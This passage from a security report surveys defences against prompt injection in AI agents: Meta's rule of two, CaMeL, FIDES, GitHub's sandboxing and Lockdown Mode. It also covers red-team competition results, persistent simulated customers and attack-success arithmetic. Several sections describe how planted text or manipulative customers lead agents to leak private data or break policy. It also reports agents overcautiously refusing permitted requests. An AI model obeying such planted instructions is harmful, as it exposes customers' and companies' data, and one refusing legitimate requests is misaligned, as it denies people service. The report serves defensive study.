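- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Suppose the shop's agent reads text from strangers and can change the email address on Ben's account, but cannot send anything outside the shop. Willison's rule is about stolen data, so it doesn't clearly forbid this, although an attacker would soon use the new address to take over Ben's account. Meta's rule does forbid it, because changing an address changes state. It also covers sensitive systems that hold no private data, such as a production server.

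Meta is more lenient in another respect. An agent that needs all three properties may still run if a person or some other reliable check supervises it and approves what it does. Meta also counts the properties per session, so the programmer could work on the salary file in one session and on the public issues in another that starts with an empty context. The salaries would then not be in the prompt when the agent read the stranger's text.

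Neither rule covers an agent's own mistakes. Glow's agents had private images and a way to publish them, but no stranger's text was involved, so they had only two of the three ingredients. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks its rule does not address.

Meta suggests keeping untrustworthy input away from a coding agent used inside a company. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material that the filter has wrongly excluded. This suits a team working on its own code, but an agent that answers bug reports from the public has to read untrustworthy input, so it would have to give up access to private data or work under supervision.

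### When to close the channel

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. The agent might begin with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its outbound channels before it opens internal systems. Dongol (2026) uses machine-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* to establish when this kind of restriction works.

Dongol first defines a leak in a way that allows disclosures the user wants. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the reference agent. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through a planted instruction gains nothing, since he could have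 obtained it by requesting a meeting. If he obtains a password-reset code, the agent has leaked, because the reference agent would never send one.

By this definition, an agent is secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool that an injection could use. Removing the tools later can fail even if the agent hasn't yet opened any private files, because it may already hold private data, such as notes from an earlier session. A planted instruction can make the agent send that data out before it loses the tools. Meta's switch is therefore safe only if the agent starts the session with no private data.

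The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted and that each injection triggers a single tool call. It also excludes tools whose output depends on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Most coding agents choose each call as they go, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, though the warning about late locks plausibly does.

Dongol's examples are also relevant to Meta's exception for supervised agents. Like the shop's confirmation codes, Alice's approval should cover one exact message, or a planted instruction could use it to send a different one. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the secret he tried to extract matches the approved text, but this reveals much less than the secret itself would.

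### CaMeL: planning before reading

A lock removes the comment tool even when the programmer needs it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, leaves the tool available and checks what passes through it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A *privileged* model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads that text. An interpreter between them, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

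Suppose the programmer says, "Issue 12 reports a bug in one of our files. Post the current version of that file as a comment so the reporter can check it." From this request alone, the privileged model might write:

```
issue = read_issue("pacman", 12)
path  = ask_quarantined_model("Which file is this about?", issue)
text  = read_file(path)
post_comment("pacman", 12, text)
```

The interpreter fetches the issue and labels it with its source (a stranger) and its permitted readers (everyone). If the issue contains an instruction to email the company's passwords to an outside address, the plan doesn't change. The privileged model has already written it, and the quarantined model cannot send email.

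The attacker can still influence the quarantined model's answer, so the model might name the salary file in the private repository instead of the buggy Pacman file. The programmer's token allows the interpreter to open that file, and it does so unless a policy forbids it. The interpreter then labels the contents as readable only by the programmer and the payroll staff. Before it posts the comment, it runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy blocks the call because anyone can read a public comment, but only a few people may read the salaries.

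Separating the two models therefore protects the order of the steps but not the data that moves between them, which is why the labels are needed. The plan already included posting a file, so separation alone would not have stopped the salaries from being posted.

The guarantee depends on the labels and policies being correct. If someone has marked the salary file as public, the interpreter will post it. The attacker can also get the wrong public file posted, which is a nuisance but not a leak. A more serious limit is that the privileged model must be able to plan the programmer's request without seeing the issues. "Work through the open issues and fix them" is hard to plan that way, because each fix depends on what a stranger wrote.

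*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that controls which services an agent may contact. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can make the agent put private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the message's contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, even in a restricted form, because some language features make it hard to prove strong properties about information flow.

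CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the plan before any tool runs. In one example, a plan reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find a colleague's email address there, and sends a message to that address. Anyone in the channel could have planted a false address. CaMeLoT traces the address to the quarantined model and rejects the plan under a policy that requires a trusted recipient. To check a plan, CaMeLoT converts it into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through them. If a path breaks a policy, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which can write a new plan.

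This avoids starting work that the interpreter would later have to abandon. Some checks must still wait until the plan runs, since a file's permitted readers may be unknown until the interpreter opens it. CaMeLoT may also reject a safe plan, because it simplifies loops and considers some paths that could never occur.

### FIDES: labels for secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source.

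When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels in the more restrictive direction. Suppose the programmer and payroll may read one file, and the programmer and the designers may read another. Only people on both lists may read a summary of the two files:

```
{programmer, payroll} ∩ {programmer, designers} = {programmer}
```

If either file came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

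Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. Under the integrity rule, it permits an action with consequences only if both the choice of tool and the arguments came from trusted data. Under the confidentiality rule, it permits the agent to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data:

```
readers of the channel ⊆ permitted readers of the data
```

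A message to payroll about the salary file satisfies this condition, and a public comment does not.

The confidentiality rule alone would stop a planted instruction from making the agent send the salaries to a stranger, but not from making it delete a file or send a misleading message. Under the integrity rule alone, the agent could publish the salaries as long as no untrusted data had influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues reason that such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional. The screenshots are a counterexample, because the developers had not meant to publish them. The confidentiality rule would have blocked their publication, so it matters more for leaks without an attacker.

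A model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole prompt. With this rule alone, one issue written by a stranger would make everything after it untrusted, and the agent could do little for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the tool result that contains the issue in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. FIDES hides a result only when showing it would make the prompt's label more restrictive.

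When the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can send a question to an isolated model and require the answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records the format in the label, and a policy may allow a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text, because the answer carries at most one bit of information. A developer who allows such answers should limit the number of questions, since fourteen yes-or-no answers can convey any four-digit code.

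Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in agents' everyday tasks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack but made the agent somewhat less useful. With the policy checks switched off, some practical attacks got through, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. The formal guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer might infer from the order or timing of its tool calls.

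### Narrower agents for support and coding

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend more limited agents, designed so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to do this, including the two-model separation and a planned program like CaMeL's.

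Simpler patterns protect less but are easier to build. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent commits to a fixed list of tool calls before it reads outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, a planted calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using this pattern with other controls. In *map-reduce*, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can cause its own misclassification, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the others.

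For coding, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider lets the agent see outside code only as a formal description of its functions. A quarantined model writes this description under strict limits, such as a 30-character maximum for function names. A planted instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion. But the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on, and a bug report would lose most of its meaning.

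They are less in favor of asking the programmer to approve each sensitive step. This is tedious, and a misled agent can avoid the approval prompt by putting the harmful request into the code it writes. The data is then sent out when the programmer runs the program.

One proposal for customer service, illustrated with a furniture shop, is an *action selector*. The model matches each request to an entry on a fixed list, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order, and software carries out that action without returning any data to the model. The customer can type anything but can obtain only what is on the list. However, the agent turns away any reasonable request that the developers didn't foresee.

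*Context minimization* is somewhat less restrictive. The agent turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message from the prompt. When the model writes the results, it can no longer follow an instruction hidden in the message, such as one to put the customer's details into a link's URL. This protects a customer whom an attacker has tricked into pasting a malicious prompt.

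In the shop example, unlike the coding example, the person typing may be the attacker. CaMeL plans from the user's request because it treats that request as trusted, and FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted. If Ben asks for Ana's order, a plan that faithfully carries out his request would expose her data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this case by preventing the agent from accessing another user's data during the session, which is the permission check from the previous section.

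Labels could provide a second check. The shop would label Ana's order as readable only by Ana and treat each reply as visible only to the logged-in customer. If a faulty query returned Ana's order to Ben's session, the confidentiality rule would stop the agent from showing it to him. Costa and colleagues treat replies as harmless in their basic design and check only tool calls, but they note that a developer can check replies too. A shop would need to do so because its agent sends information out mainly through replies. The label would not stop an impostor who had logged in as Ana.

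### GitHub's layered safeguards

GitHub has built several of these ideas into Agentic Workflows, the product that Noma attacked in GitLost. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026), it designed the product on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. The credentials for GitHub and the model provider are kept in other containers, which make the calls on the agent's behalf, so the agent cannot reveal them even if a planted instruction tells it to. A firewall allows the agent's web traffic to reach only domains the team has listed.

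An agent cannot post a comment directly. It puts the proposed comment in a buffer, which other software processes after the agent has stopped. That software checks whether the team allows this kind of change and whether the agent has exceeded a limit, such as three pull requests per run. It then removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that a separate model, which has no permission to write, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and can stop the whole run. A job with write access posts the comment only after these checks.

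Holding back the agent's writes is a strong safeguard because it works even if an attacker controls everything the agent does inside its container, though it relies on the container software and the team's settings. The model that reviews the output is a weaker safeguard, as any classifier would be, because text that fools the agent may also fool that model.

A larger gap is that these checks examine the form of the output, not where its contents came from. They can recognise a password or a suspicious link, but a paragraph from a private design document contains neither, and in GitLost a permitted comment leaked a private file. The same limit applies to the scanner that GitHub (2025) added to its MCP server, which looks for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, it might have caught an access token, but not the owner's salary, which doesn't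 look like a credential.

In March GitHub promised rules that would depend on whether a repository is public or private and who wrote the text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains a setting that limits an agent to chosen repositories and to content with a chosen level of approval. According to GitHub's documentation, the content filter shows the agent only approved content in public repositories by default. The repository list defaults to "all", so the access token determines what the agent can reach. A team that keeps both defaults and uses a broad token therefore relies on the agent never seeing a stranger's text. A team whose agent must answer strangers has to relax the content filter, and should then narrow the list of repositories.

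### Network sandboxes and restricted modes

GitHub's firewall is an example of a *network sandbox*. OpenAI's Codex has a similar list of permitted domains for programmers who turn on internet access. Such a list works however an attack is worded, and nobody has to label data. But coding agents need a fairly long list. GitHub offers ready-made sets of domains for Python and Node so agents can install packages, and it gives agents access to programs on the host machine because many of them break in a bare container.

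Data can leak through any permitted service, and a list of domains doesn't distinguish the programmer's account at a service from the attacker's. Blocking direct internet access doesn't prevent every leak either. ChatGPT's containers had no direct access, but Check Point passed data between them through the internal package store. GitHub's stated threat model excludes covert channels, which carry information through features not designed for communication.

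Links and images need separate treatment because the program that displays a reply may load an image automatically after the agent has finished, which is the channel ForcedLeak used. GitHub therefore replaces links to unlisted domains with the word "redacted", both in the text its agents read and in their output.

OpenAI now offers a stricter arrangement, Lockdown Mode, as an option. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode turns off or limits live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can still browse, but only stored copies of web pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. The restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI intends the mode for people with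 greater security needs, such as executives, and says most users don't need it.

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted instructions away from the model. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of an instruction in a stored web page. The instruction could still make ChatGPT give a false answer, even if it couldn't send the conversation to anyone.

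Some organisations depend on apps that connect ChatGPT to their other systems, so OpenAI lets administrators make exceptions by choosing which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. An administrator could let ChatGPT search a mailbox but not send from it. If sending stays on, private data can again leak out, as it did in PipeLeak.

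## Do models hold when attackers persist?

Most of the low attack success rates quoted so far come from the companies that trained the models. Some outside testers have paid people to attack models in public competitions, and others have given customer-service agents a simulated customer who keeps pressing after a refusal. Failures are much more common in both kinds of test than in the developers' recent figures, partly because the counting methods differ and partly because many of the models tested are older.

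### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. They attacked the agents in 44 simulated jobs, each with its own tools, rules and forbidden outcome, without knowing which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to produce every forbidden outcome at least once.

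One of the agents was a medical clerk that could open the records of 100 patients. Its instructions identified the current user and told it never to look up anyone else. The participant had to obtain another patient's records by talking to the clerk. The clerk's lookup tool accepted any patient number the model supplied, much like the unsafe version of the shop's `get_order`, so only the model's refusal could protect the other 99 patients. This makes the scenario a fair test of refusal, but the attack would not work on a clinic whose server took the patient number from the login.

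Confidentiality breaches succeeded in 7.8 percent of sessions with direct attacks, made in the chat, and 29.8 percent of sessions with indirect attacks, made through planted text. The figures for forbidden actions were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. Indirect attacks therefore look more dangerous, which is plausible because a user's request for someone else's records is obviously suspicious. But the two kinds of attack may have had different targets, so the comparison is rough.

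These rates count sessions in which at least one attempt succeeded, and participants could make several attempts per session. The competition's totals give a rate of 12.7 percent for all sessions and about 3.4 percent per attempt. If attempts were independent, an average of about four per session would account for the difference. Two other descriptions of the competition also appear to give rates per attempt, which would explain why they seem to disagree with the session rates. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 percent, and Gray Swan gives rates between 1.47 and 6.49 percent depending on the model.

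The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per behaviour broke 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour broke nearly all of them on most models. These figures are high because they count target behaviours and because every attack had already worked against at least one model. They still show that someone using only other people's successful attacks could, in an afternoon, break most of these agents, including agents built on two models that had not been in the competition.

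### The 2026 results on planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second competition, limited to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

Each scenario began partway through a task, such as triaging a mailbox or reviewing a proposed code change. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read, and the agent then had a single turn to act. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

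Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, both smaller Claude models, and 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5 percent on average) than against agents that used business tools (4.8 percent). The organisers suspect this is because their coding scenarios, which they adapted from real transcripts, more closely resembled the models' safety training.

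Several features of the design pushed these rates up. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike a stranger posting a GitHub issue. The organisers also asked for classifiers around the models to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

For data leaks, though, the official rates can understate the risk, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user. If an agent posts the salary file in a public comment and tells its user, the attack would count as a failure, but the salaries would still be public. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, concealed or not, in about 16 percent of attempts, almost twice its official rate. The most robust models did so in 1 to 3 percent.

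The clearest change from 2025 is that some models no longer failed on every behaviour tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 still did, but Opus 4.5 failed on only 13 of 37. Some of that improvement may be due to fewer attempts, since participants made about 12,000 on Opus 4.5, whereas the 2025 competition averaged about 80,000 per model. Successful attacks on every model also kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so a longer competition might have made Opus 4.5 fail on more of the remaining 24 behaviours.

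The results do support one part of the case for training, since developers who work on robustness appear to achieve it. Robustness depended more on which company made a model than on how capable the model was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. A business therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

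### Newer models

Gray Swan held the first round of the competition in late 2025 and five more by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also organised a three-week public contest in which participants attacked production agents, including the software that normally surrounds the model. This setup should be closer to what an attacker meets in practice.

Gray Swan (2026) launched the newest independent comparison, a public tracker, on December 1. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's two Gemini 4 models did best on planted instructions. A series of 15 attacks succeeded against them less than a third as often as a single attempt had against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition, and Google moved from last place to first. The tests differ, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain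 all of it.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes. It also does private work for the developers it ranks, and it built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The ranking shows no obvious favouritism, since an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection. A more serious limit is that the tracker, as UA.News describes it, appears to use 15 different attacks. This measures how often at least one attack in a varied set works, but not necessarily what happens when a person studies the first refusal and writes the second attack in response.

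### A strategic customer

The tracker's figures concern text planted by an outsider, but a shop also has to worry about the customer in the conversation. Researchers usually study that case with tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. The agent receives a written policy, a database and tools for changing it, and a second language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. An agent passes a task if the database ends in the correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

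The customers in tau-bench cooperate. They may ask for something the policy forbids, but they don't plan how to get it. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can do the job when customers are honest. Even with honest customers, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* got agents to change the wrong account by adding a second customer who matched the same details.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced the cooperative customer with a strategic one. In their system, CRAFT, one model reads the agent's policy and picks out the rules that block the customer's request. Other models plan what the customer should say and withhold, and another conducts the conversation. The researchers ran it on 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify.

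An agent running GPT-4o broke the policy in 42.5 percent of conversations with the ordinary simulated customer and in 70 percent with CRAFT, the strategic one. When CRAFT had four conversations per task, it succeeded at least once on 85 percent of the tasks. Even the ordinary customer's result is bad, because that customer got forbidden changes without any plan.

Breaking an airline's cancellation rules costs the airline money but doesn't usually expose another passenger. The 30 retail tasks are more relevant to cross-user exposure because the researchers added a rule requiring the agent to authenticate a customer before touching an account. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5 percent of conversations with CRAFT, and on 6.7 percent of tasks when CRAFT had four tries at each. Qwen2.5 70B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, broke it in 31.7 percent of conversations and on 46.7 percent of tasks within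 four tries.

The same model that gave in to most of the airline attacks nearly always insisted on authentication. One likely reason is that authenticating first is a definite step, whereas a decision about a cancellation may depend on circumstances that only the customer can describe. If so, a company that relies on its agent to refuse should write rules that require definite steps wherever it can. The model still broke the authentication rule sometimes, and a login required by the server would not have depended on the model following that rule.

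Nakash and colleagues also tried reminding the agent of the policy before each reply. This helped most when the reminder contained only the relevant rules, but after four tries CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80 percent of airline tasks, averaged over five models.

### Persistent customers against 2026 models

CRAFT tested models from 2024, and its simulated customer had read the company's internal policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. It tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, against a customer who knows neither the policy nor the tools. The customer tells a believable story, adapts it to the agent's replies and continues after a refusal. The agent's instructions explicitly prohibit what the customer wants.

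In a second version, the customer makes a legitimate request before one the policy doesn't permit. For example, he names a person to collect an order, which is allowed, and then asks the agent to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address, which is not. The first request doesn't authorize the second. The table shows the share of conversations in which the agent failed.

| Agent's model | Customer with no prepared strategy | Persistent customer with a prepared story | Persistent customer after an honest first request |
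|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |

Models seem more likely to give in to an attacker who makes an honest request first, a tactic that human fraudsters have long known works on people. The added conversation length doesn't fully explain this, since in a comparison on two models, conversations of similar length without the honest request produced fewer failures. Repeating the policy just before the attack made almost no difference.

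The failure rates include agents that gave in to the attack and agents that resisted it but then wrongly refused a request the policy allows, which the simulated customer makes after the attack fails. A failure rate of a third therefore doesn't mean that a persistent customer succeeds in a third of conversations. The forbidden actions also range from misdirected refunds to disclosures of sensitive data, so only some failures would expose another customer. Even so, the differences across each row are large, and a developer's result against a fixed list of attacks would not show them.

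Hashemi Rad and colleagues added ordinary code that checked each proposed change against the policy. It reduced failures by about 8 percentage points on average. The small gain may reflect the limits of this particular check more than the limits of enforcement outside the model. The code had access only to the proposed change, the database and earlier tool results, so it missed violations that depended on the conversation. It also could not make an overcautious agent complete a legitimate request.

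Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, ran a similar test on banking agents, putting four models through 107 attempted frauds. Each model handled between 49 and 65 percent of them safely. On the nine tasks about extracting customer data, three of the models were safe on seven or eight, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was safe on five. The models differed more on account takeover, where Gemini 3.6 Flash was safe on eight of nine tasks and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra on three.

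Some of these frauds depend on the order of events. If a caller gives a wrong recovery code and then immediately gives the right one, the agent should treat the correct code as suspicious. An agent that judges only the latest message will accept it. Gemini 3.6 Flash also had trouble finding the right rule. It was safe in 64.5 percent of cases when it was given the relevant policy documents, but in 51 percent when it had to search 698 documents itself.

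Pai and Xian rightly describe their results as preliminary. They ran each task once, used a language model as the only judge and counted an agent as unsafe if it failed to recognise the fraud, even if it refused the request. Nine tasks per category are too few to rank the models. Pai and Xian also work for a company that sells infrastructure for agents.

Another weakness of all these customer-service tests is that a language model plays the attacker. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Pai and Xian avoided using models with heavy safety training as attackers because they often refused the role, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues discarded conversations for the same reason. A human criminal would be more committed and probably more inventive. None of these three tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the independent figures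 for the newest models cover planted text rather than dishonest customers.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose each attempt to obtain Ben's address has a 1 percent chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. If training lowers the rate to 0.1 percent, he needs about a thousand tries to have the same chance. That improvement is worthwhile, but it does more to hinder someone typing each attempt by hand than someone using a program, which can easily make a thousand tries.

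Repeated attempts are not independent, and in the measured results they succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. Qwen2.5 70B broke the authentication rule in 31.7 percent of single conversations. If conversations were independent, at least one in four would have succeeded on 78 percent of tasks, but the actual figure was 46.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern on planted instructions. In the comparison that Schneier quotes, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once 38 percent of the time, but the reported figure was 20 percent.

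The formula overestimates because an average doesn't show differences between tasks. A success rate of 1 percent could mean that each of a hundred different requests works one time in a hundred, or that one always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request is useless, but an attacker who tries a different request each time will find the one that works by the hundredth try. The shop is better off in the second case, because its own testers can find that request and fix the flaw.

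An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, which can raise the success rate. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message attacks with whole conversations on 15 models from five companies. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with single messages and 24.7 percent with conversations. The conversations averaged about five messages, and five independent tries at 2.7 percent would succeed only about 13 percent of the time, so the conversation itself seems to have helped the attacker. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6 to 16.2 percent, about what five independent tries would give. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages. Conley and Chang tested the models alone,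 without tools or customer records.

### Limits and bans

A shop can limit how many tries an attacker gets. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, closing the account after five failed requests lowers the attacker's overall chance from 63 percent, over about 100 tries, to about 5 percent.

Detection is usually less certain than that. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds, and *d* the chance that the shop bans the account after a failed one. If neither happens, the attacker is back where he started. His overall chance of success before a ban, *P*, therefore satisfies:

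```
P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

so   P = p / (p + d − pd)
```

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (*p*), a shop that catches one in ten failed attempts limits the attacker's overall chance of success to about 9 percent. Catching half of them lowers it to 2 percent. Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. A classifier that misses most attacks can therefore still be useful, provided the shop acts on its warnings.

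An attacker whose account is banned can open another. If each account gives him a 2 percent chance of success, twenty give him about a 33 percent chance overall, so the protection a ban provides depends on how hard it is to replace an account. If opening one requires a phone number or a past purchase, opening twenty may be more trouble than Ben's address is worth to him. Meta's support assistant was available to people who had not logged in, so account bans would have had little effect there.

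Bans do even less against planted instructions. A stranger who posts the same text in a hundred public repositories gets a try whenever someone's agent reads it. Each owner sees at most one try, so none can notice a series of failures. The attacker may have trouble learning which attempts failed, which slows him down, but he would see which one worked if an agent posted a leaked file in a public comment.

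An attacker can also make his thousand attempts elsewhere. Many businesses build agents on the same few models, so he can rent the model and practise on a rough copy of the shop's agent. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks to test this. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks from weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks repeated on the same robust model succeeded at least half the time. An attacker who has rehearsed may therefore need only one or two tries at the real shop, which a limit of five would allow. Rehearsal is harder when he doesn't know the agent's tools and instructions, which participants in the competition could largely see.

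### Defences that have met only old attacks

A test with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look perfect. The standard reference on this point is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Dziemian and colleagues cite it for the finding that adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, easily bypass defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

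Tests from 2026 show the same gap on newer models. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, found that a fixed planted instruction succeeded on 4 percent of tasks against Opus 4.8 and on none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker that learned from its failures succeeded on 24 and 28 percent, respectively, within ten tries. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the computer's files or settings and the agent still finished the user's task.

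Developers now train on adaptive attacks for this reason, but training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities trained a small model separately on two collections of working attacks, 7,132 from one automated attacker and 4,282 from another. The model trained on the larger collection was less resistant. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in different words.

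The paper's training method rewards an attacker for finding new techniques. Small models trained this way resisted ready-made attacks more than 99.5 percent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 hard tasks. Those tasks were known weak spots, so 10 percent is a pessimistic estimate, but it is the relevant one for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

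Automated attacks have begun to work on real systems too. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attacking model practised in simulation and then got an AI-run vending machine in the company's office to cancel another customer's order.

### What a low rate is worth

A lower attack success rate in a well-run test is evidence that one model is harder to attack than another. Opus 4.5's 0.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5 percent came from the same competition, with anonymous models and roughly similar numbers of attackers, and Opus also did far better when the attacks were replayed. A company choosing between two models for its support desk has good reason to prefer the one with the lower rate. A low rate also means that casual attackers, who give up after a few tries, will mostly fail.

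The number of leaks to expect depends on how often people attack the agent as well as how often attacks succeed. Most customers never attack it, so an attack success rate of 0.2 percent does not mean that two conversations in a thousand leak data. If one conversation in a thousand contained a single attack, the rate would imply two leaks per million conversations. But attackers have more reason to try when the agent can reach something valuable, and neither the formula for repeated tries nor a laboratory test can determine how often they will.

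The rate also counts every success equally. One successful message to the medical clerk might expose one patient, while one message to Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent returned dozens of complete customer records. An agent that fails half as often but can reach a thousand times as many records is more dangerous, and testing the model alone won't show this.

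## Leaks in which every access was permitted

A permission check determines whether a user or program may read or change a record. Such checks would have prevented several of the recorded leaks, but each one covers only a single access. An agent can pass every check and still open the wrong customer's account, or use an employee's permissions to carry out a stranger's instruction. Answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, and data that an agent properly read for one customer can later appear in another customer's conversation.

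### Two customers with one name

In tau-bench's simulated shop, the agent uses a tool to find customers by name and zip code. The tool returns only the first match, which causes no problems in the published test because no two of its 500 customers share both a name and a zip code.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026) reports what happens when two customers share a name and zip code. The researchers took the 87 retail tasks in which the customer gives a zip code but no email address, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code to each. They ran the tasks on 13 agents built on older models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, with a language model playing the customer. In two thirds of the tasks, the customer knew only a name and zip code, which cannot distinguish the two accounts, so the researchers repeated the runs with a customer who could also give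 a street address if asked.

They compared four lookup tools:

- The original returns the first match.
- A full listing returns every match.
- A masked listing returns every match with part of the street address hidden, as in "7** Park Avenue".
- A street check runs on the server and returns no account until the customer's street matches exactly one.

The table gives the results for the customer who knew the street, as shares of conversations. The figures for the two listings are averages over both orders of the customers in the database.

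| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Disclosed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
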